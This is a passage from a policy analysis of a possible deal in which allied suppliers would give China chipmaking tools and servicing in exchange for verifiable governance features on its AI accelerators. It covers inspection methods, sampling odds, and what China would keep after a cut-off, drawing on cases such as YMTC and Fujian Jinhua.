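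ASML's dependence on China is already falling. China provided 33 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV*. If that share keeps shrinking, the Dutch government would lose less from a ban and gain less from an agreement that keeps the Chinese market open.

The other objection is that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, as Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament back the government, and some want the EU to protect its leading companies from such laws (快科技,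 *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner. He added that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely with the US on an equal footing. Xinhua and People's Daily are Chinese state media and have an interest in making the dispute look deep, but the Dutch and EU statements also appear in other reports.

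Germany also has a stake, because Carl Zeiss supplies ASML's lenses and Trumpf makes lasers for its EUV scanners. Under both versions of the bill, a country can count as a supplier if it makes components rather than whole machines. Germany may therefore have to change its controls too, and anyone promising China a secure supply of spare lenses would need its consent.

The Dutch do accept some restrictions. For seven years they have refused to let China buy EUV scanners, and they took over the licensing of older immersion scanners when they could have left it to Washington. ASML argues that bans would speed up Chinese toolmaking. An offer that kept its engineers in China would suit the company, and the Dutch government would probably support it if it had helped design the terms. The government might not support a deal that Washington had negotiated alone, using Dutch machines.

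China could also put pressure on ASML. In April 2026 the State Council issued regulations that let Beijing retaliate against foreign laws it considers an unlawful extension of another country's jurisdiction (People's Daily Online). In July, Beijing called the plan to add the MATCH Act to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ASML could face penalties in China if it stopped servicing Chinese fabs to comply with an American law. Its position would be stronger if it stopped because the Dutch government had withdrawn a licence under an agreement that China had signed.

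### What Tokyo wants

Japan's interests span more products, from photoresist to Nikon's immersion scanners. Tokyo Electron makes etch and deposition tools, as well as most of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. Canon makes less advanced scanners. 葉 lists all three companies among those that the MATCH Act would affect.

Tokyo Electron has gained from the gap between American and Japanese rules, and it would lose some orders if the offer let American toolmakers back into the restricted fabs. The Japanese government might therefore ask for something in return, such as equal treatment for Japanese tools under the agreement.

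Japan is also more exposed than the Netherlands to retaliation from Beijing. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned of a severe response if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needs for cars. Relations worsened sharply in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a military response from Japan. China told its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood.

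This dispute gives Tokyo reasons to be cautious about both supplying China and cutting it off. Voters and security officials might object to supplying advanced tools while the dispute continues. If China later broke the agreement and Japan had to stop supplies, Japanese companies could be the first to suffer. A joint decision would give Tokyo some protection, because Beijing would find it harder to single out Japan if all three governments stopped supplies on the same day.

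### Agreeing to supply and agreeing to stop

Washington can only trade what it controls. If it offered China continued servicing of ASML's scanners, Beijing could point out that ASML already provides this with Dutch approval, so the US would be adding only a promise not to interfere.

The MATCH Act would make that promise more valuable. Once ASML needed American permission to service SMIC's scanners, Washington could grant it in return for governance features. But Washington would be demanding concessions for something China had before, and using Dutch business to do so. The Dutch government, which had called the law unacceptable, would then see ASML's revenue depend on whether Huawei kept its promises to Washington. It might cooperate for ASML's sake, but this would be a poor way to begin an agreement that needs allied support for years.

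The bargain also depends on all the suppliers being willing to withhold tools and servicing. Suppose that in 2029 inspectors find 10,000 Ascend chips missing from the data centres where China had declared them. The US wants to suspend servicing until China accounts for them. China says it scrapped the chips after they failed. The Dutch government wants to see the evidence, but some of it comes from American intelligence that Washington does not want to share. ASML would lose money every week its engineers stayed away.

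If the Netherlands hesitated, an American suspension would stop only Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from supplying and servicing China's fabs. If the Netherlands acted but Japan did not, China could order scanners from Nikon and more etch tools from Tokyo Electron. Nikon's scanners would take time to install, and the ASML scanners already in China would still go without servicing, but the penalty would be weaker and ASML would lose business to a competitor.

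The three governments' record suggests that they can act together, but slowly. A delay like the 11 months between the American and Dutch rules would be far too long for a response to cheating. Before approaching China, they would need to agree on what counts as a breach, who decides, what evidence the US must share, and how quickly each government would suspend its licences. They should also agree to bar their companies from taking orders that another has had to give up. Fixed-term licences would help, since a government could stop supply by declining to renew them.

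Incentives might help as well. Both House versions would have US officials assess which incentives could persuade allies to adopt matching controls, and the same approach could work here. For example, the US could offer to cover part of ASML's losses during a suspension, or agree to exempt European and Japanese toolmakers from future unilateral rules. The exemption would cost the US Treasury nothing and would address the main Dutch complaint, but Congress would have to accept it.

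Servicing by American firms would need approval from the fewest governments. Washington could license Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to return to China's advanced fabs, and later withdraw the licences, without a Dutch or Japanese decision. Withdrawing them alone would be a weaker penalty than acting jointly, because Tokyo Electron could take over some of the work on new tools, though it could not easily maintain American machines. Dutch servicing would need The Hague's agreement and, if the MATCH Act passes, Washington's too. New scanners would be the hardest to arrange, because they would need a Dutch licence, at least tacit American approval, and an understanding with Japan that Nikon would not replace ASML if ASML had to stop supplying China.

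## Setting what China must do in return and how to check it

A promise to put governance features on Chinese AI chips would mean little until the agreement specified which chips it covered, which features they needed and who could check compliance. The supplying governments would also have to decide what to do about accelerators already in Chinese data centres, and which fabs to ask China to open to inspection.

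### Which accelerators to cover

Huawei and Cambricon lead China's market for AI server chips, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market as Nvidia slips* (Deng, 2026). If an agreement named only those two, buyers could switch to another company's chips, so the terms should apply to any accelerator above a set performance level, whoever designs it.

The usual measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half that. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP would be 16,000.

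The US already uses TPP in its export rules. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials consider sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These thresholds would be too high for governance features, because the Ascend 950 falls below both and the 960 exceeds only the bandwidth threshold, with a planned 9,600 gigabytes a second. A TPP threshold of about 4,000, a quarter of the H100's TPP, would cover both chips and leave out phone processors.

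Huawei could respond by linking large numbers of chips that each fell just below the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for the US and China, addresses this by covering any linked set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 32 Ascend 950s. The exchange could use a similar rule to require registration of clusters, even if their individual chips were too weak to need governance features.

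The draft treaty's notes say that inspectors could recognise current AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That test would miss the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory and makes up about half of Huawei's planned output for 2026.

### Which features to ask for, and who designs them

The Ascend 960 goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its circuit design is probably final, so an agreement reached in 2027 could add only features that software and the existing security circuits can support. Registered serial numbers and location checks in software are realistic first requests. Stronger attestation and tamper-evident packaging would have to wait for later chips.

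Metering, which counts the calculations a chip performs, is further from being ready. The cheapest version would rely on the performance counters engineers already use for debugging. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because the owner could reach the counters through the chip's firmware.

Washington would not trust security hardware designed by Huawei alone, and Beijing would not trust an American design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest a joint design in which engineers from both sides justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.

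Another proposal is to put two security processors in each device, one American and one Chinese, and lock the device if the two disagree. Beijing would probably object, because the United States could then lock a Chinese accelerator by making its own processor give a wrong answer. If the processors are only meant to report a chip's location or software, a disagreement should trigger an inspection and leave the chip running.

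Location checks also depend on each chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that another device with a copy of the key could answer in the chip's place. Inspectors would therefore need to see how the factory creates and installs the keys.

### Accelerators already in use

Based on Huawei's reported shipments for 2025 and Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, a census in 2027 would have to find more than two million Huawei accelerators, as well as those from other companies.

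Aarne and Petrie would start from chipmakers' records. The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to list the location, type and quantity of chips in covered clusters, with serial numbers where available. The country would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so China could not explain 10,000 missing Ascends by saying it had scrapped them.

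Engineers might be able to retrofit older accelerators with a separate security processor and a sealed enclosure. The draft treaty's notes suggest that this could take one to two years once the technology exists and somebody is tracking the chips. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so many sold in 2025 would be near retirement by then. A register and occasional visits would probably be enough for them.

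Inspectors conducting a census of Ascend chips would also see smuggled Nvidia chips, and Beijing would worry that the inspectors' reports could become evidence in American smuggling cases. Negotiators might have to limit the inspectors to recording Chinese-made chips, which would be unpopular in Washington.

### Why the checks should start at the fab

A location check works only on a chip that has the feature. If SMIC made a batch of Ascends without it, the chips would never respond to a request, and nobody outside would know they existed unless somebody had seen them being made. A deal about tools lets the suppliers ask for access to the fab as a condition of the licence for a scanner or a service visit. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up fab inspections in less than a year if they had the political will.

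China would need to declare its advanced logic fabs, the memory plants that make HBM, and the plants that package accelerators. Inspectors could count HBM stacks to check the number of accelerators that use them. Packaging plants would be the best place to count accelerators that don't use HBM, including the 950PR.

Aarne and Petrie propose registers of chips, data centres, fabs and some chipmaking tools. Inspectors would pick a tool at random and check that it was in the fab and on the production line listed in the register. They would also visit fabs at random to look for unregistered AI chips. China has only about 350 immersion scanners, so inspectors could count them all. The register should include scanners used to make ordinary chips, because a fab could switch them to making AI chips.

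Inspectors could not work out how many accelerators China was making by counting scanners. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output. But on the cautious assumptions used earlier for the ten extra scanners, each scanner could print 260,000 accelerators a year. A fab with 20 could print more than 5 million, over three times Huawei's expected output for 2026, so inspectors could not use that maximum to detect 100,000 hidden chips.

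Inspectors would need to know what the machines had done. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how they could install instruments on the machines or their power supplies, track purchases of materials and watch the exits. To find undeclared machines in a declared fab, they could compare the building with its plans and look for hidden rooms.

Watching a chip plant's exits would be harder than watching a missile plant's was under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant if they were large enough to carry a missile. But one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which could hold about 3,600 Ascend 950 dies, enough for roughly 360 accelerators at a 20 per cent yield.

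### Overseers and locked machines

Aarne and Petrie suggest that every facility making the security hardware should have cameras, strict access controls and stationed overseers, for example one from each main bloc at any time. They also suggest that manufacturing equipment could be locked to a single approved design, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorise each machine before it could make anything else.

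They mean the separate security processor, whose design would rarely change. Locking the machines that make accelerators would be harder. The scanner projects the pattern for each layer of a chip onto the wafer from a plate called a mask. A lock might let the scanner accept only approved masks, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody had put an approved label on a different pattern. SMIC also prints phone processors on the same lines, so a foreign official would be approving ordinary Chinese products every week.

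Locking only the new scanners would achieve very little. If ten scanners had locks and 350 did not, SMIC could print unapproved accelerators on the unlocked ones. ASML might be able to add locks to the older scanners through software updates, but nobody appears to have tried this. It would be easier to have the scanners record which masks they use and let inspectors check the records later.

### Testing a sample of finished chips

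Overseers could miss an altered design, so Aarne and Petrie would also test about one finished device in 1,000. Engineers would try to make it misbehave, check that its defences against tampering worked, and examine some of the sampled chips under powerful imaging equipment. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of chips tested and n is the number of altered chips. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance that all the altered chips escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so the chance of picking at least one is 63 per cent. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote gives the right formula and result but describes it as the chance of picking none.)

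| Altered chips | Chance of testing at least one | Computing power if all are Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 50 H100s |
| 1,000 | 63% | 500 H100s |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 2,500 H100s |

The method therefore works well for finding large-scale cheating but would probably miss a small batch of altered chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 100, inspectors would have to test about 3 per cent of production. At Huawei's expected 2026 output, that would be 44,000 accelerators a year, compared with 1,500 at the lower rate. Testing that many would be hard to justify for a deal meant mainly to track large numbers of chips.

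The calculation assumes that the tests always detect an altered chip. If they detected only half of altered chips, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall to 39 per cent. The calculation also assumes that inspectors sample from all production, but chips that leave the fab secretly have no chance of being tested.

### Checks at data centres

Inspectors at data centres would have to watch for fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to hide that the real ones were missing. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

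Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test that the equipment works, look for tampered labels and check the identity of everyone they meet. They also propose asking owners to return particular chips at short notice. They expect this to be highly effective, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. Inspectors could ask a Chinese data centre to send 50 specific Ascend chips to a jointly run laboratory, and use the same tests there to check whether the security features still worked.

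### Could service engineers act as inspectors?

ASML and Tokyo Electron already have staff in Chinese fabs. An engineer who replaces a scanner's light source can learn how heavily the machine has been used, and one who visits every week will notice if a scanner disappears. The machine's records could be more useful. The number of exposures gives a rough estimate of how many wafers it has processed, and a record of which masks were used could help distinguish AI accelerators from phone chips.

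ASML has sold no EUV scanners to China, but in 2026 the US government asked whether one had ended up there. According to TechSpot, citing a Bloomberg report, ASML replied that its remote monitoring systems would detect any EUV scanner that stopped, behaved oddly or went offline, and that no customer could move one without its help. This does not show that ASML can monitor the immersion scanners in China in the same way, and a Chinese fab might refuse to connect them.

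Using service staff to gather information would also make them look like spies, an accusation ASML has already faced. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), a Dutch book about the company, reports that ASML sold China more scanners in 2023 than the American and Dutch governments had informally agreed. Washington then wanted to stop ASML servicing machines in China. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, allegedly proposed that the engineers keep working there and report on their customers. According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, the book quotes a senior American official as saying ASML could be Washington's "eyes and ears in China".

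ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to such an offer "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". A commentator in Bits&Chips writes that Koc once told him privately that the US government had deliberately leaked information for some of Koc's stories about ASML. This claim is also second-hand and does not disprove this story, but the alleged offer remains unproven.

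Even an unproven story could make Beijing suspicious of an agreement that gave ASML's engineers a reporting role. Most of these engineers are Chinese nationals, who could face prosecution at home for passing information to Washington. If China expelled or arrested them, it would also lose the servicing that was supposed to keep it in the agreement.

It would be safer for the engineers only to repair machines and for inspectors both sides accept to do the checking. The agreement could list the data each scanner would send, such as its identity, location and number of exposures, and China would receive the same data at the same time. ASML might welcome such a record. DutchNews.nl (2026) notes that Washington has aired suspicions about EUV scanners in China before without producing evidence, which leaves the company trying to disprove them.

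### Undeclared fabs and Chinese-made tools

All these checks would work best at sites China had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips, because it would be too large and complicated. Their argument relies partly on how few companies make the best chips and tools, and it is weaker for Ascend chips, which SMIC makes with older scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become more feasible if dangerous AI needs less computing power, and they recommend tracking chipmaking tools as well as chips.

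*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes watching for the construction of new fabs, but inspectors would probably need help from intelligence agencies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* looks at four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites. The IAEA learned of the sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies, while in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

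Chinese-made tools are the most serious gap in verification. ASML can tell the Dutch government where it delivered its scanners, but foreign suppliers have no such records for machines from the Chinese scanner maker Shanghai Aishengna. If the 20 scanners it plans to make in 2027 performed as well as ASML's, they could print over 5 million accelerators a year in a fab that no foreign engineer had visited.

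China would therefore have to register its own scanners too, and let inspectors count them as they left the factory. It would probably resist, because this is the industry it most wants to protect from foreign interference. While China depends on imported photoresist, a partial substitute could be for Japanese suppliers to report their sales, which inspectors would compare with China's declared chip production. That check would become less useful as Chinese companies learned to make more of their own photoresist.

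Small hidden data centres would also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect only sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Beijing would probably want to exclude military sites. The draft treaty would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. China should at least report how many accelerators it sends to military sites. Otherwise, it could claim that any missing chip had gone to one.

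### Matching requests to concessions

The table is illustrative. Each row adds to the one above, and no government has proposed any of these packages.

| What China would get | What China would do in return | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| American servicing in advanced fabs | Register new accelerators, advanced fabs and foreign immersion scanners, and add location checks in software | Timed replies from chips, data centre visits and a count of scanners |
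| Etch, deposition and inspection tools | List existing accelerators and add attestation to new designs | Fab inspections, return requests and tests of one chip in 1,000 |
| A few 1980i scanners | Accept resident overseers, share machine records and register Chinese-made scanners | Monitoring of fab exits and visits to Chinese toolmakers |
| Newer immersion scanners | Build tamper-resistant metering into new accelerators | Joint design and testing of the security hardware |

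American servicing would add relatively little to China's ability to print chips, so the suppliers could accept weaker checks in return. They would learn where many of the new accelerators were, and China would not have to let foreigners live alongside its most advanced production lines.

Scanners would justify much stricter terms because they could print chips for decades. If Beijing refused to register Chinese-made scanners, the suppliers should leave new scanners out of the offer.

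## What China would keep if it broke the deal

Suppose inspectors find that SMIC has been making Ascend chips without the agreed features, and the three supplying governments stop all deliveries and service visits within a week. China would still keep the scanners it had received, the accelerators it had already made, its spare parts and everything its engineers had learned.

Access to foreign tools would therefore permanently strengthen Chinese fabs in some ways, mainly through skills and designs. The machines would wear out, and experts disagree about how quickly, but China needs so few scanners to make AI chips that it might keep up its output of them for years.

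### Measuring the retained share

The retained share is the part of the benefit from tools and servicing that China would keep after supply was cut off. For any year after the cut-off, it is

r = (output after the cut-off − output with no deal) ÷ (output with the deal − output with no deal)

Suppose SMIC could make 100 units of advanced chips a year with no deal and 120 with one. If output fell to 115 in the year after a cut-off, r would be 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent. If it fell to 105 two years later, r would be 25 per cent.

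The "no deal" figure matters a lot because ASML already services China's scanners. If the suppliers punished a breach by ending servicing that China had before the deal, output might fall to 80. The retained share would then be minus 100 per cent, and China would be worse off than if it had never signed. That would be a strong penalty, but Beijing might hesitate to sign an agreement that exposed it to one. The share could also rise above 100 per cent if the cut-off led China to make better scanners, as one lithography engineer expects.

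### What fades and what lasts

Breaking the deal would not affect finished accelerators at first. A chip in a data centre doesn't need anything from ASML, and if its only governance feature is a location check, the owner can stop responding to it. But the chips would lose value with age. If the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, any fixed stock will shrink within three years to about a sixteenth of its original size relative to annual sales.

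Spare parts last until they are used, so a fab planning to cheat could first order more than it needed and store the extra. Chinese companies have stockpiled before. Fedasiuk and Torres note that these companies had about two years to buy equipment between the American rules of 2022 and the wider Dutch ones of September 2024. A two-year store of parts would delay much of the effect of a cut-off by two years. Photoresist is an exception because it spoils.

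Process knowledge lasts much longer. SMIC's engineers know how to print 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning, and no supplier can take that back. The US tried to limit part of this knowledge in December 2024 by restricting software that adapts older scanners for multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres say Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own. But a process tuned to one scanner needs adjusting for another, so some of the knowledge would lose value as the foreign machines failed.

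Trained people may be China's most lasting gain. AI Futures Project attributes SMIC's rise as a global competitor to Liang Mong Song, who runs the company and gained his experience at TSMC and Samsung, and to the engineers he brought with him. It also cites a 2021 survey in which seven chip experts rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmaking as investment, blueprints and foreign machines to inspect combined, though with so few respondents the ranking is rough. American engineers returning to SMIC's fabs under the deal would teach their Chinese colleagues something, which would be hard to prevent or measure.

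China could keep learning from the machines after a cut-off by taking them apart. According to a Reuters report cited by AI Futures Project, about 100 recent graduates are working on dismantling and copying lithography components for China's EUV project, and those who reassemble them successfully get bonuses. An offer of only 1980i scanners would add little to this knowledge, because Chinese engineers already have plenty of machines to study. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports that 270 of China's scanners are ASML machines that can make 7-nanometre chips.

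| What China would keep | How fast it would fade | What the offer would add |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Over a few years | Any extra chips made before the cut-off |
| Scanners | Unknown, perhaps by half in one to five years | Ten machines in the example |
| Etch, deposition and inspection tools | Slower where Chinese parts fit | Potentially a lot for inspection |
| Spare parts | As the fab uses them | Potentially a lot, if orders are unlimited |
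| Process knowledge | Slowly, until chips move to a new generation | Some, from foreign engineers |
| Trained staff | Slowly | Some, mainly from American servicing |
| Designs learned from machines | Hardly at all | Little from the 1980i, more from newer scanners |

The fading times are judgements, and the figure for scanners is the least certain.

### Fedasiuk and Torres' case that a cut-off would bite

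Fedasiuk and Torres base their case on the specialist maintenance the scanners receive every six months, which ASML itself often provides on site. They think China's fleet could run indefinitely with that support.

ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* says that about 95 per cent of the company's PAS 5500 scanners, or about 1,800 machines, are still in use, although the family dates from the early 1990s. A scanner that its maker services rarely wears out, so an agreement that included servicing would preserve far more capacity than its yearly cost suggests.

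Without support, the parts that are hardest to replace would cause trouble first. Tom's Hardware reports that Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American company Coherent hold more than 80 per cent of the market for the lasers that these scanners use. The Chinese company RSLaser has a prototype, but it suits machines for 65- and 90-nanometre chips. A failed lens would be even harder to replace. Long before a scanner stopped working, its overlay would drift, so it could no longer make 7-nanometre chips but could still print simpler ones.

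*Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, from 2024, warned that a service ban might leave the advanced scanners inoperable within a year. The Dutch government never imposed the ban, so the forecast is untested. The House Select Committee on the CCP makes a weaker claim, that fabs cannot keep their production lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with the toolmakers, but a state-funded fab can run for a long time without being competitive.

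No government has ended ASML's servicing across a large fleet, so a measured rate of decline doesn't exist. A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. If half the scanners that are still working fail every h years, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(−t/h)

In the five years after a cut-off, the ten extra scanners from the earlier example would do 28 per cent of the work they would have done with servicing if h is one year, and 72 per cent if h is five years. That is equivalent to 14 and 36 years of work by a single serviced scanner. On the cautious assumption of 260,000 accelerators per scanner a year, China could print 3.6 million accelerators in the first case and 9.4 million in the second.

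The existing fleet matters more. Even if half of the remaining machines failed each year, about 34 of the 270 capable ASML machines would still work after three years and 8 after five. Those eight could print about 2 million accelerators a year, more than Huawei expects to make in 2026. Beijing could maintain them with parts from the other machines and assign its best engineers to the work.

This assumes that the etch and inspection tools also keep working and that the surviving scanners stay accurate enough. It also leaves out memory. CXMT needs immersion scanners for its best memory chips, so a cut-off would hurt production of high-bandwidth memory too. Even so, it would hurt the makers of phone chips, car chips and ordinary memory most, and Beijing would have good reason to fear it. It would do much less to reduce China's supply of AI chips in the first few years.

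The more AI chips China wanted to make, the more a cut-off would affect its AI. Huawei's optimistic scenario for 2030 needs roughly 90 to 140 immersion scanners for logic chips alone. If China's fleet of scanners had a half-life of one year, it would fall below that range within two years of a cut-off.

### The engineer's case that a cut-off would create a rival

@lithos_graphein, an engineer who claims 30 years in lithography, says that Fedasiuk and Torres' remedy would produce the opposite of what they want. The engineer is probably Lithos Graphien, who wrote *Lithography*, an earlier article in ChinaTalk, and whom ChinaTalk described as having decades of experience in the industry.

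After ASML's staff left, about 350 scanners would remain in Chinese fabs. The engineer compares this to flying 350 stealth bombers to China and leaving them there. Shanghai Aishengna, the state-backed maker of China's first immersion scanners, would be the obvious candidate to keep the machines running. It could open them and copy them part by part, with no contract to stop it.

The engineer considers the scanners' operating data even more valuable than the parts, because Aishengna has no fleet of its own to learn from and could use the data to turn a poor scanner into a good one. The engineer calls this irreversible, since China could then expand its fabs without Western machines and export controls would no longer matter.

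Continued sales have the reverse effect in this account. While a fab can buy ASML scanners, it has no reason to risk its production on a worse one. A newcomer therefore can't get its scanners into the fab to collect the data it needs to improve them. The engineer thinks selling China some immersion scanners would keep every competitor out permanently.

Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* gives a technical reason why fabs stay with one supplier. One scanner may print a layer on top of another scanner's, so the machines have to match each other's small distortions. Matching a new brand to an existing ASML fleet takes years of calibration and software work. The article gives this as one reason Nikon failed to win much of ASML's market.

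### How much China could learn by taking over the machines

The engineer's account is strongest on why fabs avoid new suppliers. It is weaker on what the fleet would teach Aishengna.

AI Futures Project points out that Chinese engineers can already dismantle the immersion scanners China owns, including some of the more advanced models that arrived before the current controls. A cut-off would change the incentive to do so more than the ability. At present, a fab that lets Aishengna take apart a working scanner may lose ASML's support for it, but after a cut-off that support would already be gone. Many scanners would also be idle for lack of parts, so dismantling them would mean less lost production.

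Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, are sceptical about how much China could learn this way. They accept that owning a machine speeds up learning about its components and reveals some design choices, but they don't think it gives the owner the experience of making thousands of interdependent processes work together, ASML's long relationships with its suppliers, or the ability to maintain the machine. They are writing about EUV. An immersion scanner is simpler, but its laser and lenses raise the same difficulty, because knowing exactly what a Zeiss lens looks like does not give a Chinese company the means to polish one.

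ASML's locally hired field engineers may be a bigger loss than the machines. If ASML had to withdraw, many of them would need new jobs, and Aishengna would surely make them offers. They are better at diagnosing and adjusting scanners than at designing them, but Aishengna would need those servicing skills to run the fleet and improve its own machines.

Chiu disagrees with the engineer and says that continued servicing speeds up China's development of its own scanners. Servicing could do this by helping China test them. AI Futures Project notes that a new scanner improves only when a capable fab runs real wafers through it. ASML's engineers keep those fabs productive, and a Chinese scanner that has to match an ASML scanner can only be tested properly if the ASML scanner works well. Chiu and the engineer may both be partly right, since servicing could help China's toolmakers a little now and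 a sudden end to it could help them more later.

If Washington and The Hague believed the engineer's argument, they would be reluctant to carry out the threat meant to hold China to the deal. Beijing has presumably read the same arguments and might doubt that they ever would. The suppliers could reduce this problem by withholding lasers, other major parts and specialist visits while leaving ASML's contracts, software locks and local staff in place. The scanners would then deteriorate, but ASML would keep the job of maintaining them.

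### Do sales hold back Chinese toolmakers?

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, agreed with the engineer that bans would help ASML's competitors when he discussed the MATCH Act in October 2026, Zhang reports. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since IO+ puts the service revenue at stake at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, in addition to its much larger figure for total Chinese sales. But ASML would also lose more than anyone if a Chinese competitor succeeded, so it has reason to think carefully about what would produce one.

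John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, shares this fear but draws a different conclusion. He told a Dutch newspaper that "Beijing will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and push ASML out of the market. His committee argues that limiting sales would not change Beijing's plans, since a 2015 Chinese roadmap already set targets for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. It also says Chinese toolmakers may already be receiving as much money as they can use. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also finds that China's lithography programme began well before the American controls.

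That is good evidence of what Beijing wanted, but weaker evidence of what the fabs were willing to buy. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes decades of official pressure to buy Chinese, with disappointing results until the controls made foreign supply look unreliable. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and reached 40 per cent in etching and thin films. The House committee's figures, 6 per cent in 2020 and 14 per cent in 2023, suggest that the share was already rising before 2024, but much more slowly.

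American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) quotes an industry insider who calls the switch to Chinese tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". It forecasts that by 2028 half the tools in every new Chinese fab could be domestic, even without government support. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, have replaced foreign machines for etching, deposition, polishing and measurement, but that lithography is still the main hurdle.

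In lithography, where ASML kept selling, Chinese companies had almost no success selling to chipmakers. SMEE earned about $50 million from one early scanner before dropping it because few customers were interested. AI Futures Project says fabs chose ASML's machines because they give better yields and process more wafers.

The contrast fits the engineer's theory, but lithography machines are also the hardest of these tools to make, so sales can't explain all of it. The theory is also little help to a negotiator in judging the effect of ten scanners. They would equal half of what Aishengna plans to make in 2027, but the fabs most likely to receive them are under close government direction, and Beijing could tell SMIC to keep testing Aishengna's machines whatever else it bought. So the supplying governments shouldn't count damage to Chinese toolmakers as one of the benefits of a deal.

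### Fabs that have already lost American support

The earliest important case is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company building a plant to make DRAM, the working memory in computers. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to it from 30 October 2018, after the American memory maker Micron accused it of using stolen designs. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA withdrew their engineers within days. UMC, the Taiwanese company supplying the manufacturing process, also suspended its work. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that the plant would stop production that March.

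Jinhua had not yet reached mass production when it was cut off, so it had few stockpiled parts and few experienced staff, and its retained share was close to zero. The cut-off set the company back years, but not permanently. An American judge acquitted it of the theft charges in 2024, and American Affairs names it among the memory makers that are expanding in 2026.

YMTC was in a stronger position. It was already making advanced flash memory when the US restricted equipment for such fabs in October 2022, and American engineers left that month. In December the US added YMTC to its trade blacklist. American Affairs says YMTC has worked ever since without American tools or American servicing for the tools it already had.

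YMTC stayed in business and kept improving its flash memory, although TrendForce had predicted in December 2022 that it might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. In January 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that the company would cut about a tenth of its workforce. But in early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found a YMTC chip with about 270 working layers of storage cells, up from 232 in the previous generation.

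The same thing happened at CXMT, which has kept expanding despite having no access to American equipment since January 2025. American Affairs calls CXMT a key incubator for Chinese equipment companies because it has had to try their machines.

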